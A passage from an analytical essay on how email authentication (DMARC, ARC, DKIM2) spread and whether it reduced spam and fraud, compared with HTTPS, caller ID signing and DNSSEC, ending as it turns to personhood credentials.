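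Even a domain owner who could safely enforce DMARC may have little reason to. Suppose a company sends 100,000 genuine messages a month and 0.2% of them fail DMARC because of forwarding or a supplier it forgot to authorize. Under `p=reject`, up to 200 genuine messages a month may go undelivered, and some will be invoices or replies to customers. If fraudsters are sending 10,000 forgeries of its mail, blocking them mostly benefits the people who would have received them. The company benefits only to the extent that victims would have blamed it or stopped trusting its mail. If nobody is forging its mail, it gains nothing and may still lose the 200 messages.

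A reader named Sean Kamath described this position in a comment under Berezin's article. He runs two small mail servers for fewer than ten domains, all used by his family. Gmail already puts much of his mail in spam, and Hotmail claims he is on a block list. He has considered `p=quarantine`, but he fears it would make things worse and has no time to process the reports. Berezin replied that free software could handle the reports after one evening of setup. That is little work, but it would bring Kamath no obvious benefit.

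The provider rules don't change this calculation, since a bulk sender at `p=none` already complies. Gmail can already refuse misaligned bulk mail, so moving to `p=reject` adds protection mainly against forgeries sent in small numbers or to receivers without such a rule.

### Yahoo and AOL, April 2014

Yahoo showed what can happen when a domain used by ordinary people enforces DMARC. In spring 2014, criminals sent millions of people phishing messages that appeared to come from acquaintances with Yahoo accounts. According to *Yahoo to Expand Use of Strict DMARC Policy* (2015), a notice from the DMARC group, the criminals had secretly collected data on who knew whom, which made the messages very effective. In early April, Yahoo published `p=reject` for yahoo.com.

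John Levine, who later became an editor of the revised standard, learned from his church's mailing list that asking receivers to refuse forged mail can also block legitimate mail. As he wrote in *Yahoo addresses a security problem by breaking every mailing list* (2014), a subscriber posted from her yahoo.com account, and Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo itself refused the list's copies. The copies had failed DMARC, as list mail often does, and Yahoo had asked receivers to refuse mail that failed.

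The damage spread to people with no connection to Yahoo. List software commonly removes an address that keeps refusing mail, so a Gmail user could lose a subscription because somebody else on the list had posted from Yahoo. Supporters of DMARC had argued that large providers would make exceptions for legitimate lists. Levine's lists sent no spam and used both SPF and DKIM, but the providers refused their mail anyway. He advised list owners to suspend posting from yahoo.com addresses and to tell Yahoo users to open an account elsewhere.

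AOL adopted the same policy, `p=reject`, on 22 April. On a mailing list for network operators, Hale (2014) quoted AOL's statement that it "sincerely regret[s] the inconvenience" to legitimate senders and replied, "No they don't." Levine explained in *AOL has a security hole, and it's our problem* (2014) that criminals had taken AOL users' address books and were sending spam in their names, mostly through other internet providers. The policy blocked a fair amount of this spam, but it also broke newspapers' "email this article" buttons and Gmail's feature for sending from another account's address. Yahoo put the number of affected mailers at 30,000. Levine complained that Yahoo and AOL had suffered the breaches but everyone else had to bear the burden of the repairs.

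Grooten (2014), in *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists*, thought Yahoo probably accepted the disruption because too few people still subscribed to mailing lists to outweigh the serious abuse of its domain. Yahoo seems to have been satisfied with the result, because in October 2015 the DMARC group announced that Yahoo would extend the policy to more of its domains.

Yahoo's case fits the account of incentives above. For most domains, the owner bears the risk of enforcement and outsiders get the benefit. But Yahoo was under attack, so it gained directly from enforcement, and much of the lost mail belonged to outsiders.

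### Attempts at repair

Mailing lists adapted first, by rewriting the visible From address. A message from bob@example.com might appear to come from `bob=example.com@user.somelist.example`. List operators accept this as unavoidable, according to the IETF, but subscribers no longer see the author's real address, which DMARC was meant to protect.

ARC (Authenticated Received Chain), an experimental protocol finished in 2019, was designed to make the rewriting unnecessary. Each forwarder records whether the message passed authentication on arrival, then signs that record. If the alumni server in the earlier example used ARC, it could attest that the shop's receipt had passed SPF before forwarding caused that check to fail.

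But a criminal can also run a forwarder and sign a false record. Adams and Levine report that receivers therefore needed a reputation system to decide which signers to believe, and that in about ten years nobody built one for the whole internet. Receivers instead kept lists of trusted forwarders, which worked between known partners but couldn't cover the huge and changing number of other forwarders. ARC also didn't show what a forwarder had changed, so a receiver couldn't tell a harmless footer from an inserted link.

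Adams and Levine proposed in April 2026 that the IETF reclassify ARC as "Historic", its label for retired protocols. Not everyone in the DMARC working group thought it was time. Seth (2026), who had seen evidence of strong adoption, had argued in January that ARC should stay until a successor's specification retired it. CaptainDNS (2026), a commercial blog, says the proposal is a decision about standards and that no provider is switching ARC off because of it.

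The revised DMARC standard of May 2026 mostly offers advice on the problem. It also drops the `pct` tag and adds a test mode. Before its release, Länge and colleagues doubted that the revision would have much effect soon. Records still begin with `v=DMARC1`, so owners don't have to revisit old ones.

The most ambitious repair is DKIM2, which Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026) describe in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*. A mailing list that adds a footer would also attach a "recipe" for restoring the earlier version of the message. The receiver would use it to remove the footer, check the author's original signature against the restored text, and identify exactly what the list added. Every system that forwards the message would add its own signature, including the address it is sending to, so a receiver could detect when someone resends a validly signed message to thousands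 of strangers.

Receivers would still have to judge whether a change is acceptable and whether to trust the system that made it. But the change would be visible, and judging it is easier than taking an unknown forwarder's word.

DKIM2 is not yet a standard. The ninth revision of the working group's draft is dated 1 November 2026, and PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained* (2026) reported in August that no mailbox provider had deployed it. If the IETF finishes DKIM2 in 2027 and it spreads as fast as the original DKIM did, it would cover about three-quarters of Gmail's legitimate mail in 2033 or 2034. Two of the draft's three authors work for Yahoo and Google, which could start using it before then. Thousands of mailing lists and small forwarders would also have to install it, because a list that adds a footer without a recipe still breaks the author's signature.

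## Did spam and phishing fall as authentication spread?

Forgery of protected domains fell sharply, in one case within days. The evidence that authentication reduced other kinds of abuse is much weaker. Spam's share of email has fallen by almost half since 2011, but most of the decline came before many domains had DMARC. Gmail users reported fewer scams in late 2024, but Google had also introduced new filters over the preceding year. Reported losses from business email fraud were higher in 2025 than in 2022.

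DMARC checks only whether a message may use the domain in its From line, so it acts directly only on forgery. Any effect on total spam, scams in the inbox or money lost must be indirect.

### Forgery of protected domains

*New Data Reveals the Significant Value in the Protection Provided by DMARC* (2014), published in February by the group behind DMARC, gives early results from its members and other companies that used DMARC. The most dramatic came from Twitter, which counted nearly 2.5 billion messages forging its domains in 45 days of monitoring, about 55 million a day, with peaks above 110 million. After Twitter published `p=reject`, the number dropped to a few thousand within days. DMARC reports also list messages that receivers refused, so if Twitter took its count from those reports, criminals had largely stopped forging its domains.

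DMARC protected more than 85% of the people who received Facebook's mail. Michael Adkins, an engineer at Facebook, suggested that forging the company's mail therefore no longer paid well, and that criminals had "moved on to other targets". That was good for Facebook, but it doesn't mean that total fraud fell.

Most of the companies quoted, though not Twitter, belonged to the group promoting DMARC, and the group presumably chose the best results to publish. Google's product manager described a "reduction of 5000%" in forgeries of a large corporation's mail, which can't be right as printed because no count can fall by more than 100%.

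HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, provides a longer record. Criminals often use its name to offer fake tax refunds. According to CIPP's *HMRC cuts 300 million scam emails* (2016), a notice from a payroll professionals' institute, criminals sent half a billion emails with forged @HMRC.gov.uk addresses in 2014 and again in 2015. In 2016 the number fell by 300 million, or 60%.

The steady baseline makes chance an unlikely explanation for the reduction. ITPro's *How HMRC fends off phishing attacks* (2017) links it to `p=reject`, but HMRC's *Combating phishing* (2016), dated 25 November, announces that DMARC is only now fully in place on @HMRC.gov.uk, by far the most abused of its domains. Most of the 300 million must therefore predate the full policy there. HMRC had been adding controls gradually across its domains, and those earlier steps probably caused much of the reduction.

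HMRC expected criminals to switch to addresses that looked less genuine, and some evidence suggests that they did. HMRC asked for the removal of 16,069 malicious web pages in the year to May 2017 and 20,750 in the following year, according to HMRC (2018). Some of that 29% increase may reflect a more thorough search. Other criminals invented government addresses, such as taxrefunds@gov.uk. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, responded with "synthetic DMARC", which extends DMARC's protection to invented addresses, according to ITPro's *NCSC hails successful proprietary anti-phishing technique*.

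For a while HMRC also became a less popular brand to impersonate. It was the 16th most phished brand in the world in 2016 and the 146th by the end of 2018, a fall that the NCSC credited to several of its services, according to Computer Weekly. But phishing with UK government themes more than doubled in 2020, and HMRC was the brand that criminals used most, according to *Report shows surge in government themed phishing* (Say, 2021). NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 5th Year* lists 12,516 web addresses used in HMRC-themed attacks in 2021, about a quarter of all those with a government theme. By then @HMRC.gov.uk had been under full DMARC protection for about five years.

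### Spam as a share of email

Kaspersky, a security company, has published spam's share of email for many years, most recently 44.99% for 2025 (Kaspersky, 2026). The last column of the table converts each share into a ratio, which shows the decline more clearly.

| Year | Spam as a share of email | Spam messages per 100 legitimate ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 82.2% | 462 |
| 2011 | 80.3% | 408 |
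| 2012 | 72.1% | 258 |
| 2017 | about 56% | about 127 |
| 2025 | 44.99% | 82 |

The ratio fell by 37% in 2012 alone. It fell by about the same proportion from 2017 to 2025, while DMARC adoption rose from under 5% of popular domains to about half of those on EasyDMARC's list. If DMARC were the main cause, the ratio should have fallen faster in the later period.

DKIM is more likely to have contributed to the fall in spam, because it covered most of Gmail's legitimate mail by 2013. Kaspersky named stricter DKIM policies at mailbox providers as one reason for the drop in 2012, but it also gave others. Nearly every email service had a spam filter by then, and the filters typically caught at least 98% of spam. Legal advertising had also become much cheaper. Kaspersky estimated that spammers' customers paid at least $4.45 per click, at a price of $150 per million messages, while a click on a Facebook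 advertisement cost about $0.10. Some botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and some schemes that paid spammers to advertise medicines had also been shut down in 2010 and 2011.

Legal advertising gave sellers of ordinary goods a reason to abandon spam, but it was no use to anyone sending malware. Spam's share of email fell by eight percentage points in 2012, while the share of emails with malicious attachments fell only slightly, to 3.4%. In 2025 Kaspersky's customers encountered over 144 million malicious or potentially unwanted attachments, 15% more than in 2024.

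Phishing hasn't obviously declined either. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, observed 3.76 million attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025 (*Phishing Activity Trends Report 4th Quarter 2025*). The true number may be higher, because some email systems now stop users from forwarding phishing messages to the organisations that count them.

### Scams that reach the inbox

Mailbox providers rarely publish how much abuse gets past their filters, so the closest available measure is user reports. In the first month of the 2024 holiday season, Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams than a year earlier, according to Google. Total email traffic surged over the same period. This was the first holiday season since Gmail began requiring bulk senders to authenticate, and Google says unauthenticated mail fell by 65% that year.

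But Google credits the 35% to new security features, especially AI models, and its post doesn't mention authentication as a cause. One of the models is a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malware. With it, Google blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports each day. Just before Black Friday, Google added another that evaluates hundreds of signals when a risky message appears and selects a response.

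A small improvement in filtering could account for the whole result. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If the filters used to miss 1 abusive message in 1,000 and now miss 0.65 in 1,000, users see 35% less abuse even if criminals send as much as before. The sender rules may have helped the filters, but Google's figures can't separate the effect of the rules from that of better filtering. User reports also leave out scams that the victims never recognized.

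The early DMARC results have the same weakness. PayPal's American customers reported over 70% fewer suspicious emails during 2013, and phishing reports by Outlook.com users fell by more than half. The DMARC group called DMARC "an important contributing factor", so better filters and other causes may also have contributed.

### Money lost

Business email compromise is a fraud in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to trick an organisation into sending money. The FBI received 21,832 complaints about it in 2022, with losses of just over $2.7 billion, according to figures quoted in Cloudflare's *2023 Phishing Threats Report* (2023). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion. Losses rose by a little over a tenth in those three years, while Google, Yahoo and Microsoft introduced their bulk-sender rules. The average loss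 per complaint hardly changed, at a little over $120,000.

Over the same period, the losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI doubled, from $10.3 billion to $20.9 billion, so the share due to business email compromise fell from about 26% to 15%. That smaller share is weak evidence that DMARC made email safer, because much of the growth in total losses came from investment fraud, which cost victims $8.6 billion in 2025. Most of that money went to cryptocurrency scammers, who the FBI says usually make contact through texts, social media, advertisements or dating apps.

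DMARC can also do little about business email compromise. In 2025 analysts at Cloudflare (2026) found attempts to steal about $123 million from its customers this way, typically around $49,000 at a time. Most of the money was sought in messages that showed someone else's name beside the sender's address, and DMARC doesn't check that name.

### How much abusive mail is authenticated?

Most spam and phishing email passes some form of authentication. In the year to May 2023, 89% of the messages that Cloudflare classed as malicious, fraudulent, spoofed or spam passed at least one of SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Passing one check is a low standard, since a message with a forged From address can still pass SPF for the criminal's own domain.

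A pass is therefore nearly useless as evidence that a sender is honest. Google found in 2016 that 97.4% of the non-spam mail reaching Gmail passed SPF or DKIM. If 45% of incoming mail is unwanted, as in Kaspersky's data, and Google's and Cloudflare's percentages apply to it, a message that passes at least one check is 43% likely to be unwanted, compared with 45% for the average message. A message that passes none is 78% likely to be unwanted. That is a strong warning sign, but if losing a genuine message is ten times as bad as admitting an unwanted one, refusing a message is only worthwhile when it is at least 91% likely to be unwanted.

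In the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare classed 15.4% of the mail it scanned as spoofed, but only 10.7% of all scanned mail failed DMARC or came from a domain without a policy, according to figures TechnologyChecker compiled from Cloudflare's data. Even if all of that 10.7% was spoofed, at least 30% of the spoofed mail must have passed DMARC. If the spoofed, malicious and spam categories don't overlap, at least 65% of all the abusive mail passed.

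Over the preceding year, the share of mail passing DMARC rose from 87.5% to 89.3%, and the share classed as malicious doubled from 5.4% to 10.7%. The doubling is doubtful, though. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the malicious share jumped in October 2025, probably because Cloudflare had improved its classification system. The share did not rise steadily after that. It went from 7.6% in November to a peak of 17.8% in May 2026, then fell to a provisional 8.7% in September.

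Cloudflare also keeps revising its figures for recent months. TechnologyChecker first published a malicious share of 19.0% for June 2026, but Cloudflare's data later showed 9.7%.

The mix of mail may have changed as well. Cloudflare reported that over 93% of messages passed SPF in February 2024, but only 80.9% did in the third quarter of 2026. Senders are unlikely to have abandoned SPF just after Gmail and Yahoo made it compulsory for bulk mail, so the drop probably came from new Cloudflare customers or a change in how Cloudflare measures. The data therefore don't establish that malicious mail doubled, but they also don't show that it fell as authentication spread.

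### Why another Cloudflare sample has a 46% failure rate

The 46% DMARC failure rate mentioned earlier comes from Cloudflare, which also found that 43% of the same 450 million emails failed SPF and over 44% lacked a valid DKIM signature. The 46% rate is compatible with the much lower rate in the quarterly data if Cloudflare had already flagged most of the 450 million emails as suspicious.

Cloudflare doesn't define the sample, but several details suggest it was skewed towards malicious mail. The figure appears in a discussion of phishing, and Cloudflare detected link-based threats in 25% of the same 450 million emails. Only 5.6% of all the mail it analysed in 2025 was malicious, so a random sample would be unlikely to contain so many threats. The sample is also small. Cloudflare processed about 13 billion emails in the year to May 2023, and at that rate 450 million is less than two weeks'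 mail.

The totals also fit this explanation. In the third quarter of 2025, between 12.8% and 25.6% of the mail Cloudflare scanned was abusive, depending on how much its categories overlap. If 46% of the abusive mail failed DMARC, those failures would make up between 5.9% and 11.8% of all mail. That is less than the 12.5% of all mail that failed DMARC or had no policy to check that quarter.

DMARCPulse's *Why 46% of All Emails Fail DMARC* (2026) instead attributes much of the failing mail to legitimate senders whose messages were forwarded or sent through a supplier that wasn't set up properly. It adds that a domain's SPF check fails if it requires more than ten DNS lookups, a limit that companies with many online suppliers often exceed. These faults are real, and some of the 46% is probably legitimate mail, but DMARCPulse doesn't say how much. It also treats the sample as representative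 of all email, which the quarterly data contradict.

The 46% doesn't contradict the earlier 89% either. A forged message that passes SPF but fails DMARC would count towards both figures.

Cloudflare's spam rate was 4.5% in 2026, while Kaspersky's was 45% for 2025. A difference in samples may also explain this gap, as Cloudflare says its customers may be filtering out some spam before their mail reaches the company.

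### The routes that authentication leaves open

The simplest ways around DMARC are lookalike domains and false display names, which it was never able to stop. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* describes attacks on hospitals from domains that resembled those of real insurers and medical institutions, with words such as "-insurance" or "-med" added. A false display name can work with any address, because someone who sees a message from "Anna, Finance" may never look at the domain.

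Newly registered domains have no history for a filter to judge. In the year to May 2023, domain age was a warning sign in 30% of Cloudflare's detections. Cloudflare counted a domain as new if it had been registered or had changed owners within 48 hours of the email. Criminals can avoid that label by waiting longer. In one pattern Cloudflare describes, the attacker sets up the domain weeks ahead and links to a harmless web page, then turns the page into a fake login page once the email has arrived.

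A compromised account is even harder to detect. If a criminal takes over a supplier's mailbox, his messages come from the supplier's own server with a valid signature, and he can reply within an existing conversation about a real invoice. Cloudflare stopped one such attempt that would have cost a client $5.5 million.

Criminals also send mail through reputable services. Kaspersky found that spammers had sent messages from genuine OpenAI addresses by putting their text into OpenAI's team invitations. The mail passed DMARC because OpenAI really had sent it.

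### Does authentication make reputation work?

Defenders of authentication can accept all of this and reply that the benefit comes later, when receivers build up a reputation for each verified domain. Suppose Gmail's users like the newsletters from example.com. Authentication lets Gmail favour those newsletters without also favouring forgeries of them. On this view, if example.net sends scams that pass DMARC, Gmail can tell which domain to block, and can block it without also blocking everyone else who uses the same mail server.

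Some evidence suggests that a sender's reputation helps receivers filter mail. Cloudflare reported that in 2025 over 99% of messages from addresses ending in .christmas or .lol were spam or malicious, so a receiver could distrust those endings and lose very little legitimate mail. Criminals also behave as if reputation matters. One phishing service, which charged $355 for 30 days, promised to reach the inbox by using "warm" IP addresses, which already had a good record. Sending through Amazon's or SendGrid's bulk-mail services serves the same purpose.

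But receivers could already attach a reputation to the sending server's internet address without authentication. In July 2026, that reputation was a factor in 69% of the threats Cloudflare flagged, and a newly registered domain was a factor in 43%, according to TechnologyChecker. To measure what authentication adds, a provider would have to run the same filter with and without the verified domain and compare what each version missed. None of the figures from Google or Cloudflare comes from such a test.

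The bad reputations of domain endings also go out of date. In February 2024 Cloudflare named .associates, .academy, .directory and .bar among the worst. In its review of 2025 it named .christmas, .lol, .cfd, .sbs and .best. Criminals probably move to whichever endings are cheap and easy to register, and receivers have to learn again which ones to distrust.

How much this protects people depends on what a new domain costs compared with what the criminal hopes to gain. Suppose a domain costs $10 and receivers block it after 10,000 messages. A spammer then needs $1,000 worth of domains to send a million messages. Kaspersky put the price of sending that many at $150 in 2012, so the domains would make spam nearly eight times as expensive. But $10 won't deter a fraudster who hopes to steal $49,000 with one false invoice. Reputation could therefore reduce bulk spam considerably and have almost no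 effect on business email compromise, which is consistent with the figures for both.

If each person could get only one personhood credential, a banned scammer would find it harder to replace than a domain, but might still borrow or steal someone else's. Compromised accounts would remain a problem because a good reputation makes an account more useful to whoever steals it.

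## Did web encryption and caller ID authentication follow the same course?

Web encryption spread much as email authentication did. Sites adopted it voluntarily, and Chrome, the most widely used browser, began warning people before opening unencrypted sites only after encryption covered nearly all browsing. Caller ID authentication was required before it was widely adopted. The deadline US law gave phone companies fell three years after the industry set up the system, and five years after that deadline only about half of calls arrived with a signature.

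### Web encryption

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website and uses a certificate to show that the browser has reached the domain in the address bar. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust, issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Plain HTTP does neither, so an attacker on the same network can read or alter the page.

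The IETF described HTTPS in a standards document in 2000, but it was still rare six years later. Site owners usually had to pay for a certificate and install it by hand. In 2015, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates through an automated process (APNIC, *Ten years of Let's Encrypt*, 2026). It now serves more than 700 million websites (Aas, *A Note from our Executive Director*, 2025).

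*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS's share of page loads in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off. The table lists Chrome's main steps and the HTTPS coverage at the time of each. The 2018 figures come from Google (2018) and Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*.

| Date | Step | HTTPS share in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Let's Encrypt starts issuing free certificates | 30–45% |
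| About September 2016 | Google announces that Chrome will gradually label HTTP pages | 42% on Android, 67% on ChromeOS |
| February 2018 | Google announces a "Not secure" label for every HTTP page | Over 68% on Android and Windows, over 78% on ChromeOS and Mac |
| July 2018 | The label takes effect | 76% on Android, 85% on ChromeOS |
| 2022 | Chrome offers an optional warning before HTTP sites open | About 95–99% |
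| October 2025 | Google announces that the warning will become the default | Public sites only: nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows, over 99% on Android and Mac |
| October 2026 | The warning becomes the default for everyone | No newer figure |

Firefox's HTTPS share followed the same pattern at a lower level. Let's Encrypt reports that it rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years and has stayed there, though the US share is close to 95%. The difference between the two browsers may be partly due to where their users live.

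Free certificates and browser labels arrived so close together that these figures can't separate their effects. Announcing the full label doesn't seem to have changed the pace, though. On Android, the encrypted share rose about 26 points in the seventeen months before the February 2018 announcement and about 8 points in the five months after it, roughly 1.5 points a month in both periods. Chrome was already labelling some pages by then, so this comparison doesn't show whether labels in general had an effect.

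The label was a mild penalty. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, call it the strongest warning a browser could give without spoiling the user's experience when so much of the web used HTTP. People often overlook the label, and it appears only after the browser has connected, when an attacker may already have acted. Under the new default, Chrome asks the user's permission before making an insecure connection.

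Chrome made the stronger step practical by limiting the disruption to honest sites and their visitors. Users can continue past the warning, and it doesn't reappear for HTTP sites they visit regularly. Chrome also exempts private addresses, such as a home router's, because a certificate authority can't check who owns an address that thousands of networks reuse. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Google expects most people to see none. Thompson's team also contacted the companies behind the most HTTP traffic a year in advance. Many used HTTP only to redirect visitors to an HTTPS page and had never got round to changing it.

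Even so, Chrome didn't make its change until about six years after HTTPS use levelled off, and Gmail introduced its bulk-sender rule eight years after measuring 97.4% coverage. Near-complete coverage made both changes possible, but it didn't bring either about quickly.

Google can act faster in Chrome when only a few organisations have to do the first part of the work. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (Google, 2026), published on 3 December, gives certificate authorities and websites just over three months, until 15 March 2027, to stop relying on one type of authority key. After that, visitors to an affected site will see a full-page warning. Google had contacted every authority that uses such keys before publishing the deadline.

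Criminals adopted HTTPS too. Anyone who registers a lookalike domain can get a certificate for it, and since 2015 the certificate has been free. Few phishing sites used HTTPS in 2016, but by late 2020 about 84% did, according to the Anti-Phishing Working Group. HTTPS still protects people against interception, but they can infer almost nothing from it about whether the site's owner is honest.

### Caller ID

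A caller can make a false number appear on the recipient's phone, much as a fraudster can put someone else's address in an email's From line. STIR/SHAKEN is the US phone industry's defence. The caller's phone company adds a signed record to the digital message that sets up the call, and the receiving company checks the signature with a public key. The record includes the calling number and one of three attestation levels, which FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the US telecommunications regulator, defines as follows:

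- **A (full):** the company put the call onto the network, knows the customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number.
- **B (partial):** the company put the call onto the network and knows the customer, but has not verified the link to the number.
- **C (gateway):** the company has no relationship with the caller, as when it passes on a call from abroad, or it can't meet the conditions for A or B.

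A dental clinic's call should get an A if it comes from the number the clinic's phone company assigned to it, and a B if the clinic displays a number from another supplier that its phone company hasn't checked.

The industry set up STIR/SHAKEN, the caller ID authentication framework, and its governing body, STI-GA, in 2018 (STI-GA, 2026). Congress then required phone companies to implement the framework on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021. Small companies had until 2022 or 2023 (FCC, *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions*, 2025).

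TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, measures the share of calls that still carry a signature when they reach the receiving company. That share was 42.8% in January 2025. It fell to 38.0% that September, the lowest in eighteen months (TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025)), then rose to a record 54.8% in August 2026 (TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026)). The data come from hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus products, so they may not represent the largest carriers. TMCnet's *Robocalls Aren't Going Away* (2025) reports that the largest carriers signed and verified 84% of the calls between them in early 2025, while only 21% of calls from smaller providers carried valid signatures.

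### Why signatures disappear on the way

The signature travels in the message that internet-based phone networks use to set up a call. Older networks use a different kind of message, which has no place for it. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) explains that a single older segment anywhere on the route removes the signature, even if the companies at both ends have modern equipment. A mailing list that breaks a DKIM signature causes a similar problem, except that the phone network loses the signature entirely.

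A company that pays to sign its calls can therefore lose the benefit in somebody else's network. Two trade associations, INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), complained about this in a filing to the FCC. Eight of the filings summarised in TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* raised the problem of older network segments.

The FCC proposed in 2025 that companies either replace their older networks or carry the caller's information across them some other way, such as sending it separately over the internet. In March 2026 it made older networks easier to retire. Rural carriers support the move to all-internet phone systems but object to paying a disproportionate share of the cost, according to Law360's *Rural Telecom Providers Worried Over IP Transition Costs*.

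Some of the loss may be deliberate. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* raises the suspicion that some providers route calls through older parts of the phone network to hide that they signed them. It offers no proof, but providers have a clear incentive to do this because a signature identifies the company responsible and an unsigned call still gets through.

### Signed robocalls

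In August 2026, 1.6% of the A-level calls in TransNexus's data were robocalls, compared with 3.8% at B and 7.8% at C. A-level calls made up 33.8% of all calls, B-level 5.7% and C-level 8.0%. (TransNexus counts another 7.3% as signed but doesn't explain them.) These shares and rates imply that robocalls with an attestation level made up about 1.4% of all calls. TransNexus puts robocalls at 3.2% of "all calls". If that includes unsigned calls, about 43% of robocalls arrived with an attestation level, only slightly less than the 47.5% of all calls that did.

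On those numbers, an unsigned call is barely more suspicious than a signed one, so refusing it would make no sense. Even if losing a genuine call were no worse than receiving a robocall, the threshold formula would require about 98% coverage before phone companies should refuse unsigned calls. The law required phone companies to sign calls but allowed them to keep delivering unsigned ones.

An A is somewhat reassuring, but much less than its definition suggests. The FCC's 2026 proposal cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 robocalls that used a fake recording of President Biden's voice.

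The proposal also repeats an estimate by Numeracle, a caller-identity company, that 48% of illegal calls have A-level attestation. In TransNexus's data, A-level calls make up about 17% of all robocalls, or 39% of those with an attestation level. If Numeracle left out unsigned calls, its 48% should be compared with the 39%, which is much closer, although "illegal calls" and "robocalls" are different categories.

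This failure is worse than email's, because the phone company vouches for the customer, and one careless or dishonest company can vouch for a caller using somebody else's number. In email, a fraudster who passes DMARC with example.net still can't sign as example.com, because he lacks the key. Any credential that relies on many issuers, including a personhood credential, has the same weakness as caller ID.

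The governing body has done little to remove bad signers. The FCC reports that the body has acted on its own initiative to permanently revoke companies' permission to sign only when they failed to pay fees or supply revenue data. The FCC now proposes stricter vetting of the companies that sign calls.

The FCC has a stronger tool, which applies to companies rather than individual calls. Phone companies may accept calls only from providers listed in its Robocall Mitigation Database, which held about 9,300 filings when staff reviewed it for the 2025 evaluation. *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025, including eight in November 2026 for ignoring requests to trace calls.

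Total robocalls have not clearly fallen. *Another Monthly Drop in Robocalls* (2025) reports that they were nearly 12% higher than a year earlier in the first four months of 2025 but only about 2% higher over the first ten, and that October's total was almost 24% lower than a year earlier. Many robocalls are legal, and the FCC was removing companies over the same period, so signing may have contributed little to the autumn decline.

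### The three cases compared

| | Email | Web encryption | Caller ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from standard to mandate | Nearly 17 years, from DKIM (2007) to the bulk-sender rules (2024) | 18 years to the "Not secure" label, 26 to the default warning | 3 years |
| Coverage at the mandate | Probably above the 97.4% of Gmail's legitimate mail measured in 2016 | 76–85% at the label; about 97% to over 99% of public page loads a year before the warning | Unknown, but probably below the 42.8% of January 2025 |
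| Who could impose it | A few mailbox providers | Browser makers, above all Google | Congress and the FCC |
| Cost to the adopter | Small for one server, months of work for a large organisation | A fee and manual work before 2015; free and automated for most public sites since | Software and certificates, plus new equipment for older networks |
| Effect on abuse | Less forgery of protected domains, little clear effect on other fraud | Less interception, but most phishing sites use it too | Many illegal calls carry an A; no clear fall in robocalls |

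Chrome's warning is only loosely a mandate, since visitors can click through it. No receiver in email, web encryption or caller ID refuses everything that lacks proof. Gmail's strictest rules cover only bulk mail, Chrome exempts private sites, and phone companies deliver unsigned calls. In all three, large numbers of abusers obtained valid proof. Large organisations also adopted first, leaving small operators and old equipment, which are harder to convert.

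Web encryption and caller ID authentication differ most in how they reached the mandate. Google waited until coverage had passed 95% to make its two changes, because acting sooner would have hurt its own users. Congress could act at low coverage because it required only signatures, and five years later too few calls are signed for receivers to change the default. A government can therefore bring a mandate forward by a decade or more without bringing the default change forward by nearly as much.

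### A protocol that stalled

These three cases are worth studying here because they all reached a mandate, so they can't show how often an optional protocol gets that far. DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the domain name system so that a computer can detect a forged answer to a lookup, helps correct for this selection bias.

The IETF published the current version of DNSSEC in 2005, two years before DKIM. The operators of the domain name system's top level signed it in 2010, and .com followed in 2011. Yet in the mid-2020s only about one in twenty .com domains was signed, and only about a third of internet users used lookup services that checked signatures. Those services reject bad signatures but accept unsigned domains. Refusing unsigned domains would cut their users off from most of the web, including many of its largest sites.

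In 2008 the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to sign their domains with DNSSEC by the end of 2009. The order increased signing on .gov but gave businesses with .com addresses no reason to sign theirs. In the Netherlands, the .nl registry offered registrars a discount for signed domains, and more than half of .nl domains are signed.

Elsewhere, domain owners have little incentive to adopt DNSSEC. An owner who mishandles a key change can make the domain unreachable for everyone whose lookup service checks signatures. The benefit is also small because HTTPS already catches much of the same attack. If a forged answer sends a browser to the wrong server, that server normally has no valid certificate for the domain. DNSSEC had a finished standard, government support and twenty years to spread, but no early adopters gained from it and no large receiver had a reason to demand it.

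## How far have personhood credentials spread, and who could require them?

Personhood credentials are in much the same position as DNSSEC. World, the largest system built to prove that each user is a different person, has about 18 million verified users, or 0.3% of the world's internet users. No large social platform appears to require such a credential from all its users. Current rules mostly require other things, such as proof of age or a national identity number.

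### How a personhood credential works

Suppose a woman wants to join an anonymous forum that allows one account per person. She first enrols with an issuer, which has to check that she is a real person and that it hasn't already given her a credential. Adler and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The issuer can ask for an official document that is hard to get twice, such as a passport. It can measure part of her body, such as an iris, and check for a match among earlier applicants. Or it can rely on people it already trusts to vouch for her, though someone with several separate groups of friends might then collect several credentials.

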